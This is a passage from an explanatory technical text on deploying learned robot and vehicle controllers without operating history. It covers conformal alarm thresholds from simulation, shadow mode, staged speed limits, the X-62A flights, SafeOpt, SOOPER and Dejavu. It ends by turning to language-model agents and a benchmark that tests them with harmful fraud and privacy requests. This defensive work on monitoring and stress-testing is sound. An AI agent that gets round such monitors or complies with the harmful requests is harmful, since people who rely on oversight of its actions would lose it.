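Suppose the cart's collision rate is 1 in 1,000 both in reality and in simulation. With 100 paired runs, there is about an 80% chance that neither the real nor the simulated cart collides in any run. Every difference, and therefore the correction, is then zero. The prediction-powered estimate equals the simulator's collision rate, and an analyst who relies on the variance of the observed differences would conclude that that rate needs no correction. But 100 real runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 3%, by the rule of three.

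The operator can learn more from each run by measuring something that varies from run to run, such as the smallest gap between the cart and an obstacle. Sim2Val worked well for this kind of quantity. But a large average gap doesn't rule out an occasional collision. If the gap is 60 centimetres in 999 runs and zero in the thousandth, the average falls by less than a millimetre. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only averages, and leave measures of the worst outcomes to future work.

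## Setting alarm thresholds from simulated normal behaviour

Collisions are too rare for the cart's operator to learn much from counting them, but a failing cart often behaves abnormally before it collides. Its brakes may respond late, for example, or a wheel may drag. An alarm can react to such signs by slowing the cart or switching it to its default policy. The alarm needs a *threshold*, the point at which behaviour is abnormal enough to act on. At Blue Cut, badly chosen thresholds caused healthy solar plants to disconnect.

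Engineers usually set thresholds from a record of normal operation, which a new machine doesn't have. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that needs no examples of past faults, but even this detector produces no results until the second month of operation. Until then, engineers can set thresholds from simulated normal operation.

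### From simulated runs to a threshold

Engineers first choose an *anomaly score*, a number that rises as behaviour becomes less normal. For the cart, a small model could predict the wheel speed one second ahead, and the score would be the difference between the predicted and measured speeds. Engineers then simulate many normal runs with varied loads and floors, and compute the scores.

The network that will drive the real cart should also drive the simulated one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a shortcut that used a robot's training demonstrations as the record of normal behaviour. The detectors then mistook successful runs for failures because their predictions were worse in the situations the policy itself reached.

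*Conformal prediction* is a way to turn the scores into a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Given n normal scores, sorted from lowest to highest, and a tolerated false-alarm rate a, the threshold is the score with rank

(n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up

With n = 999 simulated scores and a target false-alarm rate of a = 0.01, the threshold's rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the alarm sounds whenever a new score exceeds the 990th smallest. If the new score comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions among them. Ten of those positions are above the 990th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000. This holds for any distribution of scores, but a 1% rate needs at least 99 simulated scores.

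*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that the scores used to set the threshold must not come from the detector's training data. A detector fits that data unusually well, so those scores would be too low. The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 999 scores that the simulator might have produced. The true rate for any one set is usually between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99,999 scores, which a simulator can easily generate, that range shrinks to between 0.94% and 1.06%.

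### False alarms per day

At one independent check per second, or 86,400 a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would give the cart about 864 false alarms a day. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, does the same calculation for an industrial plant that checks its readings every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. There, a rate of 1% gives about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% gives about three.

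To average one false alarm a day while checking every second, the operator would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 86,400 checks, and at least 86,399 scores from normal behaviour to set the threshold. A simulator could produce these overnight. But with 86,399 scores, the threshold is the highest one, so it depends entirely on how accurately the simulator reproduces the most unusual second of normal behaviour.

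Another option is to score each run by the highest value it reaches. The 1% false-alarm rate then applies to runs, so a cart that makes 200 runs a day has about two false alarms a day. This also avoids assuming that each second is independent of the next, which is false for most machines. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its thresholds this way, from whole robot movements. *OGAM* (2026), a monitor for robot arms, ignores the first two seconds and stops the robot only if the score stays high for three seconds. That removes brief false alarms, but a cart moving at 3 metres per second would travel 9 metres in that time.

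### When simulated and real scores differ

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that if a normal score from the real cart were mixed in with the simulated scores, each score would be equally likely to be the real one. The sim-to-real gap breaks this assumption.

The false alarm rate on the real cart can exceed the simulated rate by at most the *total variation distance* between the simulated and real scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Here the event is the score exceeding the threshold. If its probability is at most a in simulation and the distance is e, its probability on the real cart is at most a + e. With a = 0.01 and e = 0.05, up to 6% of checks could be false alarms, or 5,184 a day.

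This bound is a worst case. If the simulated scores follow a bell curve and the real ones follow the same curve shifted upwards by half a standard deviation, the distance between the two is about 0.20. The bound then allows a false-alarm rate of 21%, but the actual rate is 3.4%. If the real scores are shifted downwards by the same amount, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.24%, but a fault has to be larger to set off the alarm.

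The simulator only has to reproduce the detector's scores, so the simulated floor can look nothing like the real one if the detector's errors on both are similar. Nobody can measure e before the first real run, but a few normal runs can expose a large mismatch. If the simulator is right, about half of the real scores should be above the simulated median, and the chance that 18 or more of the first 20 are above it is about 1 in 5,000. This check tests only the middle of the distribution, so it can miss a mismatch in the highest scores, which determine the threshold.

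### Thresholds from synthetic images, tested on real ones

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) measures how badly a threshold set from simulated data can fail. The paper's network estimates a satellite's position and orientation from a photograph, and a spacecraft needs these estimates to approach the satellite safely. A conformal threshold sets the size of an uncertainty region around each estimate. The true position and orientation fall outside the region exactly when the score exceeds the threshold, so these misses correspond to false alarms.

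They set the threshold on computer-generated images and tested it on 9,531 photographs of a physical model of the satellite, some in diffuse light and some under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight:

| Tolerated miss rate | Actual rate, diffuse light | Actual rate, direct light |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 19.6% | 34.0% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 89.4% |
| 30% | 89.6% | 98.5% |

The guarantee held at the strictest threshold, probably because a few large errors on synthetic images had pushed that threshold above most of the real scores. At 10%, it had already failed badly. An operator who checked only the first row would have trusted the simulator too much.

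*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) used the same collection of images with a simpler network and got much worse results. Regions that should have contained 90% of the rotation errors contained 21–38% in diffuse light and 9–15% in direct light. The shortfall therefore depends on the detector as well as the simulator, so an operator can't reuse another team's estimate of it.

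Chenni and colleagues largely corrected their threshold by using a second network to make the synthetic images look like the real ones. With a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the actual rate fell to between 6% and 8%. This method required real photographs, but no record of the satellite's true position. A new machine may not have any real photographs before it starts work.

### Reweighting and recalibration

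Sometimes the simulator models individual situations correctly but produces them in the wrong proportions. Suppose 50% of simulated runs are on dusty floors, compared with 90% of real runs. The analyst can count each dusty run 1.8 times (0.9/0.5) and each clean run 0.2 times (0.1/0.5), then find the threshold from the weighted scores. Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) that this method needs accurate weights and assumes that the machine behaves the same way in a given situation whether it is simulated or real. Weighting also can't add a situation that the simulator never produced, such as an oily floor.

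Once the real cart is running, its own normal scores can gradually replace the simulated ones. With one score per run, 50 runs in the first week can support a false-alarm rate no lower than 1 in 51, or about 2%. The software can also keep adjusting the threshold as the cart runs. For a target rate of 1%, it could raise the threshold by 99 small steps after each false alarm and lower it by one step after each normal check without an alarm. These changes balance when 1% of normal checks cause alarms. But somebody has to establish which alarms were false, and Dolgov points out that nobody can do this for a spacecraft navigating in orbit.

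Recalibration is dangerous if the machine is faulty from the start. Suppose 20 of the first 999 scores come from runs with a dragging brake, and these are the 20 highest. The threshold, which is the 990th-lowest score, then comes from a faulty run, and the alarm will miss about half of later faults of the same kind. If the brake drags on every run, the alarm will treat dragging as normal.

*Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) describes an alarm threshold that follows gradual changes but excludes very high scores from each update. The detector checks for a fault before updating the threshold. This keeps a sudden fault out of the baseline, but slow wear can still alter it.

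The simulated baseline is useful even after real data arrive, because it doesn't change as the machine changes. If the cart's first runs look abnormal compared with the simulation, a technician should check the cart before anyone recalibrates the alarm, since the difference may come from the brake rather than the simulator.

### Testing with injected faults

The conformal guarantee limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed faults. A detector that gave every second a random score would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it would miss 99% of faults.

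To measure missed faults, engineers inject known faults into simulated or recorded data and count how many the alarm detects. For the cart, they could weaken the simulated brakes by 10%, 30% and 50%, and record how often the alarm sounds and how far the cart travels before it does. This would expose a flaw in the example score. Weak brakes don't affect the cart's speed until it brakes, so the alarm couldn't sound until the cart was already using them to stop. A short brake test at the start of each run would fix this by revealing weak brakes before the cart depends on them.

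Blakely added disturbances that mimicked cyberattacks to data from a simulated chemical plant and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. He compared 11 detectors on both at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. When the disturbance was an oscillating flow, the best conventional detector flagged every disturbed reading in the simulation but 6% in the real data. The best neural network flagged all the readings from drifting sensors in the simulation and 10% in the real data. No detector caught an attack that replayed old readings in place of current ones.

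The gap may not be due to simulation, because the two plants are different and each detector trained on data from the plant where it was tested. But the results are a good reason not to quote a simulated detection rate for a real machine. They also show that a detector can miss an obvious fault. One designed to detect rapid changes scored a frozen sensor as less abnormal than a healthy one, because a frozen reading never changes.

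Injection tests also leave out faults that nobody thought of or that the simulator can't produce. For example, the distillation simulator in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) was built to supply data for detectors, but it can't reproduce foaming or sensor drift.

### A monitor for a walking robot

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The monitor's neural network had learned from simulated runs what the robot's sensor readings normally look like. On the robot, the monitor checked the readings 50 times a second and raised an alarm if a single reading or the overall pattern was too unusual.

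The team set the thresholds using three one-minute runs on the real robot that they had verified as normal. They took the highest score in those runs and added a safety margin, which gives no conformal guarantee. They then made 15 normal runs and 63 with a deliberate problem, such as a push, an extra load or a motor failure. The monitor, with an added check for readings outside their normal range, caught 56 of the 63 problems and raised one false alarm, during a difficult ten-minute run. The best of three other detectors caught 18 and raised two false alarms.

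This is good evidence that a detector can learn in simulation what to look for. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, because one false alarm in 15 runs rules out only rates above about 28%. It also doesn't test thresholds set in simulation, since the thresholds came from the real robot. Most operators could probably manage three minutes of supervised operation. The monitor's comparison of the real robot with the simulation also exposed wrist motors that the team had set up incorrectly.

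How well a detector transfers from simulation to a real machine can also depend on which signal it uses. *FactoryNet* (2026) reports a test in which detectors trained on simulated data looked for a payload fault in a real robot arm. Each detector's score was the probability that it rated a faulty example above a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors based on motor current scored 0.90 to 0.99. Those based on how closely the arm followed its planned path scored only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.94 for one trained on real data. The simulator had been partly fitted to normal runs of the real arm, and a new machine would have no such runs to use.

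### What an unproven alarm should trigger

Most alarms will be false even if the threshold works as intended. Suppose the cart develops a fault in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and the alarm catches 90% of faults and sounds falsely in 1% of normal runs. In 10,000 runs, it catches 9 of 10 faults and sounds falsely about 100 times, so only about 8% of alarms are real. If the true false-alarm rate is 7%, only about 1% of alarms are real. A gap of that size is plausible, since in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025), thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate in one simulator produced rates of up to 7% on rough ground in another.

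The first response to an alarm should therefore cause little disruption, be reversible and help if the fault is real. Slowing the cart from 3 metres per second to 1 meets these conditions because it cuts the braking distance to a ninth, and a false alarm only delays the cart. A hard stop could throw a pallet, so the operator should run that response in shadow mode at first. After 300 normal runs without a false trigger, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% per run on the false-trigger rate. Clear evidence of danger, such as a measured deceleration below the minimum assumed by the safety filter, should still stop the cart from the first day.

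If 40 carts share a threshold from one simulator, the simulator's errors affect all of them. On the first cold morning, stiff grease could set off every alarm at once. This is another reason for the alarm to slow the carts instead of stopping them.

An alarm also shouldn't retrain the network automatically. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* uses its detector to decide when to adapt the controller, and warns that a false alarm can make the policy drift. For the cart, retraining after a false alarm would change a working network because of an error in the simulator.

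## Widening the controller's authority as data arrive

Alarms and filters reduce the network's authority. The operator also needs a way to increase it, because a cart that can only move slowly through empty aisles is of little use. Each extension is a small cold start, since even a long operating record at 1 metre per second contains no data on driving at 2 metres per second.

### Shadow mode

Besides testing a new safeguard, shadow mode can test the network. The simple controller that follows the painted line drives the cart while the software logs what the network would have done with the same sensor readings.

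A few days of logging will expose many ordinary faults. The network may take 30 milliseconds to compute a command rather than the 10 used in simulation, or an installer may have swapped the connections for the left and right wheel sensors. The log also shows how often the network's commands differ from the line follower's and how often the safety filter would have overridden them. Engineers can examine each of these cases before the network controls any motion.

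But the log can't show what would have happened if the network had been driving. Suppose the network steers one degree too far to the left. If it were driving and didn't correct itself, the cart would be 35 centimetres off the line after 20 metres. In shadow mode, the line follower keeps the cart on the line, so the log contains a one-degree disagreement at every step but no evidence about whether the network would have corrected the drift.

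People's reactions are missing too. Staff who step around a cart moving at 1 metre per second might freeze in front of one moving at 3. A network that uses its own past commands as input has a further problem, because the cart did not carry out those commands.

Shadow mode therefore tests single commands, and only in situations the line follower gets into. After 3,000 shadow runs in which the filter would have rejected no commands, the rule of three puts the rate of runs with such a rejection below about 1 in 1,000 while the line follower drives. The rate could be much higher once the network drives, because the cart will then reach different positions at different speeds.

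### Limits that move in stages

The next step is to let the network drive the cart within tight limits and relax them as operating data accumulate. The limits can apply to the cart's speed, the area where it may go, or the size of the network's commands, as when the LeLaR team raised the caps on its satellite's wheels.

Speed is a useful limit because the energy of a collision grows with its square. At 1 metre per second, the cart hits with a ninth of the energy it would have at 3. If the operator accepts one collision per 1,000 runs at full speed and tolerates the same average collision energy per run at every stage, the slower stages need far fewer clean runs for 95% confidence:

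| Speed limit (metres per second) | Energy compared with full speed | Tolerated collision rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/36 | 3.6% | 82 |
| 1 | 1/9 | 0.9% | 332 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 0.225% | 1,330 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Injury isn't exactly proportional to energy, and a slow cart can still crush a foot against a shelf, so the operator may want stricter rates at low speed. The larger difficulty is that 332 clean runs at 1 metre per second support a claim only about that speed. Moving to 2 metres per second is an extrapolation, and the operator should have a reason for it beyond the number of clean runs. One good reason would be that the cart's measured stopping distances have matched the predictions at every speed so far.

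The operator should also check whether a clean record is due to the network or the filter. If the filter intervened in 40 of the 332 runs, the record shows that the filter works at this speed but is weak evidence about the network. A drop in interventions is better evidence for relaxing a limit than an absence of collisions, as long as nobody has loosened the filter in the meantime.

Lowering the limit should take much less evidence than raising it, because an unnecessary reduction only wastes time. The limit should drop automatically after a collision, a stop that takes longer than the filter allows for, conflicting readings from two sensors, or a change to the network's weights, the brakes or the floor. A person should approve each increase.

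### The X-62A

The US Air Force used stages like these to let learned controllers fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet that can imitate the behaviour of other aircraft. The controllers came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

The programme began with simulated dogfights. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024), the simulated F-16s beat human pilots in all five, but their AI agents had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Between that stage and live flight, teams first test the software in a purely simulated aircraft, then connect real hardware to the simulation, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

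DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the developers loaded their agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, in early December 2022. AFRL counts 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December. More followed in April 2023, and in September the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the team began these encounters with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

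Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time, but never had to during the dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. In May 2024, FlightGlobal reported that a safety pilot still accompanied every flight. Over 17 months, the programme greatly widened what the agents could do but kept a safety pilot who could take back control.

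At 1,200 miles per hour, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot can help only if the test plan leaves enough room to react. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis of a planned formation flight, describes a buffer distance that gives the pilot space to recover the aircraft if the test breaks a safety boundary. Automatic "safety trips" act as a second switch behind the safety filter. The plan also requires engineers to simulate every scenario before anyone flies it.

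The flights are weaker evidence about any single controller. Edwards Air Force Base says the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the last flight used very different software from the first. Even 21 flights of one unchanged program without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight.

In September 2024, the aircraft carried a safety filter that supervised a human pilot's commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 planned tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. The cart's operator could similarly have an engineer drive the cart at a shelf by remote control, since a well-behaved network might not test the filter that hard for months.

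### Learning outward from a safe start

In a staged plan, people choose each new limit in advance. A learning algorithm can instead estimate each safe limit from its own measurements. Sui and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, SafeOpt, in 2015.

Suppose the operator wants to find the fastest safe speed for a corner. At 1 metre per second, the cart clears the shelf by 40 centimetres. The operator assumes that each extra 0.1 metres per second reduces the clearance by at most 5 centimetres. If so, the cart can take the corner at up to 1.8 metres per second without touching the shelf. It tries 1.6 and measures 30 centimetres, which raises the safe limit to 2.2. At 2.2 it measures 12 centimetres, which raises the limit to 2.44. Each trial is safe given the earlier ones, and the steps shrink as the cart approaches the shelf.

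SafeOpt does this with noisy measurements, using a statistical model that gives a range of plausible clearances for each untried speed. Its safety depends mainly on the assumption about how quickly clearance can fall as speed increases. If the tyres suddenly lose their grip at 2 metres per second, clearance may fall faster than assumed, and the trial at 2.2 may end in a collision with the shelf.

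Wendl and colleagues note that such methods have worked on real machines, but that they can tune only a few parameters and usually don't account for how each action changes the situation for the next action. A network that drives the whole route has thousands of weights and makes many decisions in sequence.

Luo and Ma (2021) extended the idea to such policies in *Learning Barrier Certificates*. Their algorithm starts with a safe policy that achieves almost nothing. It learns a model of the machine, finds a region in which the policy provably stays safe if the model's error estimates are right, and explores inside that region. As data make the model more accurate, the region can grow. On simple simulated tasks with two to four state variables, the algorithm had no safety violations, while earlier methods had hundreds before reaching a decent reward.

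They also found that if the safe policy takes over too often, it supplies most of the data and the learner discovers little that is new. To avoid this, they explore with a slightly randomized version of the safe policy, which rarely needs correcting.

### SOOPER

SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues tested on the race car, applies the same principle to a cost budget. A cautious policy from a simulator or from old data serves as the default. Before each action, the software makes the following check:

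1. The learning policy proposes an action.
2. The software adds up the cost that the current run has incurred so far.
3. It forecasts the cost still to come if the machine takes the proposed action and then follows the default for the rest of the run. The forecast is pessimistic, because it includes a penalty wherever the learned model of the machine is uncertain.
4. If the sum is below the budget, the machine takes the proposed action. If the sum reaches the budget, the default acts instead.

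In symbols, the learning policy may act at step t only if

cost so far + γ^t Q(s, a) < d

where d is the budget, Q(s, a) is the pessimistic forecast for action a in state s, and γ^t discounts later costs.

Suppose the cart's budget is an average of 0.01 collisions per run and there is no discount. The network proposes taking a corner at 2 metres per second. The model predicts a cost of 0.002 for doing so and then following the default, but there are no data from taking this corner quickly, so the penalty for uncertainty adds 0.012. The total of 0.014 is over budget, and the default takes the corner slowly. After 50 more runs, the model is less uncertain about the floor and the penalty has fallen to 0.004. The total is now 0.006, so the network's action is allowed. If the cart had already scraped a shelf on this run, and the operator had set the cost of a scrape at 0.005, the total would be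 0.011 and the default would act again.

The forecast assumes that the default takes over after the proposed action, so the network can enter situations that the default would avoid, if the default can get out of them easily enough. As new data reduce the penalty, the network's authority grows without anyone changing a limit.

After each run, SOOPER updates its model with the new data and trains the learning policy on simulated runs inside the model. A simulated run ends as soon as the check would have switched to the default. The policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the default would have earned from that point, so it learns to avoid triggering the switch when it can do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, which leads it to collect the data that will widen its authority.

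### Results in simulation and on the race car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other learning methods on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and a race car. Each method started from the same default policy and continued learning on a machine with different physics. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within its budget throughout learning on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or beat that of any other method that stayed within the budget.

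The simulated race car is the most convincing of these tests because its default came from a model that ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground, while the simulator used for the test included them. SOOPER also stayed within its budget on every task when random errors changed each command by up to an eighth of its full range.

In another experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a target half as wide as the one its original policy had trained on. A competing method that used emergency braking as its default stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which fell back on the original policy. Braking only keeps the robot safe, whereas a default that can do part of the task also leads it towards useful places to explore.

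The real race car had to reach a point behind three tyres. The team repeated the training five times from a default made in a simulator, and reward rose as already described. It then repeated the experiment with a default trained on 25,000 steps recorded from the real car, and the average cost again stayed within the budget.

That budget limits the average cost. The cost of touching a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the team could meet the limit even if a few runs included a gentle bump. The cart's operator could not accept occasional gentle bumps into people. Wendl and colleagues do not limit the probability of reaching particular dangerous states, which they leave to future work.

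### What SOOPER takes as given

The safety proof assumes that the default stays within the budget under every model in a starting set, and that the real machine is in that set. If the set comes from a simulator, somebody must supply a limit on the simulator's error in every situation.

On the oily floor, the cart's braking falls outside the assumed range and the forecasts are too optimistic even about the default, so switching to the default may not keep the cart within its budget.

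The experiments do not test this assumption. Wendl and colleagues describe their simulated defaults as known to be safe before learning began. The results are good evidence that SOOPER can improve on a safe default without becoming unsafe, but an operator can't use them to recognize a safe default on the first day.

The proof also uses known limits on how sharply the machine's behaviour can change. In practice, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, and engineers choose how heavily to penalize that uncertainty. In one simulated task, a larger penalty improved safety but slowed progress. On a new machine, the operator would have to choose the penalty before seeing its effect.

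### Judging a candidate on the default's runs

SOOPER lets the learning policy act during training. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a method called Dejavu that keeps a new policy away from the real machine until it has passed a test. The default supplies all the real data for that test:

1. Engineers train a candidate in simulation, starting from the default and penalizing large departures from it. They then freeze its weights.
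2. The default drives the real machine. The software records each state, action and cost.
3. The software reweights these records to estimate what the candidate would have cost.
4. It calculates an upper bound on the candidate's average cost.
5. If the bound is within the limit, the candidate becomes the new default. Otherwise the old default keeps driving and collects more data, until the test runs out of its allowance and refuses the candidate.

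The reweighting in the third step, called *importance sampling*, estimates how the candidate would perform without running it. Suppose the default takes a blind corner slowly 80% of the time and quickly 20%, while the candidate would take it slowly 40% of the time and quickly 60%. In 100 recorded corners, the default went slowly 80 times without a scrape and quickly 20 times with one scrape. The candidate would take the corner quickly three times as often as the default (0.6/0.2), so each fast corner counts three times. It would take the corner slowly half as often (0.4/0.8), so each slow corner counts half. The one scrape happened on a fast corner, so the estimate for the candidate is 3 scrapes per 100 corners, compared with 1 for the default.

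This provides more than a shadow log alone can, because the default took some fast corners and the log records what followed. For a run with many decisions, the software multiplies together the weights of all the actions up to each cost. The resulting estimate of the candidate's cost is correct on average and includes the effects of its earlier actions on later situations.

### A bound that survives constant checking

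If an operator checks the results every evening and promotes the candidate as soon as they look good enough, a conventional significance test will produce too many false positives. Ten evenly spaced looks at a two-sided 5% test raise the chance of at least one false positive to about 19%, because random variation can produce one at each look.

Dejavu uses a bound that stays valid however often the operator looks. It works like a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the candidate's cost will come in below the limit. After each recorded run, the gambler's capital K changes according to

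K_new = K_old × (1 + λ(m − Y))

Here Y is the weighted cost of the run on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the limit on the same scale, and λ is the size of the bet, which the software fixes before Y is known.

If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, the gambler can't expect to make money, so the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The software can therefore promote the candidate whenever the capital reaches 40, with at most that chance of promoting an unsafe one.

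Suppose the limit is 0.1. Dejavu never bets more than half the capital, so a run with no cost multiplies the capital by about 1.056 and a run with the maximum cost halves it. The gambler's capital reaches 40 after 69 runs with no cost. If one run has the maximum cost, 13 more runs with no cost are needed.

### One error budget for all updates

A team that keeps improving its network will run this test many times. If each test has a 5% chance of promoting an unsafe candidate, twenty independent tests of unsafe candidates have a 64% chance of promoting at least one. Dejavu fixes a total risk for the life of the system and divides it among the tests. In the simplest version, test k receives 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total. These fractions (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) never add up to more than 1, however many tests the team runs.

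With a lifetime risk of 5% and a limit of 0.1, the shares are:

| Test | Share of the risk | Capital needed | Runs needed if none has any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 69 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 89 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 240 | 102 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 400 | 111 |
| 20 | 0.012% | 8,400 | 168 |

Later tests are stricter, but the number of runs grows slowly because the gambler's capital compounds.

The full method wastes less of the risk budget because, when a candidate passes, its test's share is added to the next candidate's. Tangri and Calliess prove that this keeps the total risk within the budget, because a correct promotion uses up none of it. If candidates keep passing, the share levels off at about 3.2% for a 5% budget. When a candidate fails, the next one can be tested on the same recorded runs, since the default hasn't changed.

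Engineers may not use the current default's records to train or choose a candidate that they will evaluate on those same records. This rule will be inconvenient in practice. If the records show that the simulated floor has too much grip, for example, the team cannot use them to correct the simulator until the default changes.

### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks. In the first, a simulated two-legged runner has to go as fast as possible without exceeding 3.21 metres per second. In the second, a robot has to reach a target without entering any of 16 hazard areas. In the third, a character crosses a small frozen lake and tries to avoid icy tiles.

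The "real" environments were also simulations, with physics that made the training simulator too optimistic. For example, the runner's motors were 10% to 30% stronger than in training, and the robot in the second task also responded one step late. Each task had 20 training runs.

On all three tasks, Dejavu kept the risk of deploying an unsafe policy within its 10% allowance, of which 7.5% was for the updates and 2.5% for the first default. It also earned more reward than the other two methods that stayed safe, an older off-policy test and SPiDR. The off-policy test hardly improved on the first policy. SPiDR deploys each new policy without a test, and the team had to tune its penalty separately for each "real" environment. A fourth method learned directly in the real environment and earned the most reward, but it often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

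Twenty training runs are too few to confirm a 10% risk, because even if none had deployed an unsafe policy, that would rule out only rates above about 14%. Dejavu also needs a lot of data. On the runner, it used an average of 9.57 million real steps, which would take the race car about 44 hours at 60 commands per second. With the paper's settings, the first candidate for the runner needs more than 400 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each, even if none has any cost.

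### When weights multiply

Those numbers are high partly because importance weights multiply across steps. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the default to choose each recorded action in a run, the run's weight after 50 steps is about 117. In another run, where the ratio is 0.9 at each step, the weight after 50 steps is about 0.005. The estimate then depends mostly on the few runs with large weights.

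Dejavu keeps candidates close to the default and caps the total weight at about 2.7 in the experiments. If the ratio is 1.1 at every step, the weight reaches that cap at the eleventh. The cap stabilizes the calculation, but it can only lower the estimated cost, which can make a candidate look better than it is. The guarantee therefore assumes that no weight reaches the cap.

The paper's figures show that this assumption did not strictly hold. The average weight should be 1, but after capping it was 0.80 for the runner, 0.92 for the second task and 0.98 for the lake. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step for the runner, the estimate could understate the cost by up to 20, against a limit of 5. That is a worst case, since weights need time to grow and early costs count for more. Still, the proof does not guarantee the good results on the runner, which were observed only in the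 experiment.

If the default never varies its actions, the test cannot evaluate a candidate that acts differently. For example, if the line follower always takes the corner at 1 metre per second, there are no records of what happens at 2, and the importance weight would require dividing by zero. The operator could make it take one corner in ten at 1.2 metres per second. But that creates a slightly different default, whose safety also needs checking, and the new data would cover 1.2 metres per second rather than 2. A candidate can therefore move only a little beyond the default at each promotion.

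Rare collisions are harder still, because checking a limit on them takes a long record. Like SOOPER's budget, the limit applies only to expected cost. Suppose the cart's limit is one collision per 1,000 runs, with at most one collision in any run. With the same cap on the weights and a 2.5% risk of error, Dejavu can promote a candidate only after about 20,000 collision-free runs by the default. If the candidate drove the cart itself, 3,700 such runs would be enough, but people would be exposed to the risk of an untested policy.

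### What the simulator and the first default contribute

A poor simulator can stall Dejavu's progress for months, but it doesn't raise the risk of promoting an unsafe policy. More candidates will fail the test, and those that are safe may need more data to pass. Suppose the cost limit is 5. A candidate with a true cost of 1 is 4 below the limit, while one with a true cost of 4 is only 1 below it. The second needs at least about four times as many runs, and up to about sixteen times as many if the costs vary a lot from run to run.

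The method still needs a safe default that is already running. Tangri and Calliess let the operator either establish the default's safety by design or test the first policy on its own real runs. Testing exposes people to an unproven policy, the same problem the operator faced on the first day. The cart's line follower could be the default because it is slow, simple and already familiar, but it would first have to vary its actions.

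The guarantee also assumes that each run is independent and that neither the machine nor the mix of starting conditions changes. Records from summer can't be used to approve a candidate for a cold floor in January. When the operator opens a new area, the default has to drive there first to collect new records, at a speed that is safe where no cart has driven.

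## Language-model agents with no history

Suppose the warehouse office also uses a language-model agent to reorder packaging, answer suppliers' emails and correct the stock records. Li and Zhao (2026) point out in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that agents like this can move money and delete records. An agent's safety therefore depends on what it does as well as what it writes.

The agent works in the same kind of loop as the cart. The model is the policy, and its observation is the *context*, the text it receives. The context includes the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and everything that has happened so far in the session. The model's action is a *tool call*, such as an order for 200 boxes, which ordinary software carries out. The result goes into the context, and the model chooses its next call. Unlike the cart's speed commands, an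 order for boxes can usually wait a minute, so a program or a person has time to check it.

An agent can lack history in two ways. In an *empty session*, the context contains no earlier tasks. This happens whenever somebody opens a new conversation, even if the model has been in use for a year. A model that has *never been deployed* has no operating record, however long its current session. Adding earlier tasks to the context may help with an empty session, but it can't supply an operating record.

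### The first request of a session

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tested whether agents handle a harmful request differently when it comes first. Its benchmark, SODA (Safety Over Depth for Agents), simulates 16 environments, such as a bank account and an email inbox, each with three to eight tools. Each environment has five scenarios, for a total of 80, and each scenario has five harmful requests involving fraud, privacy violations and similar abuses. The scenarios also include ordinary tasks that use the same tools, such as checking a balance.

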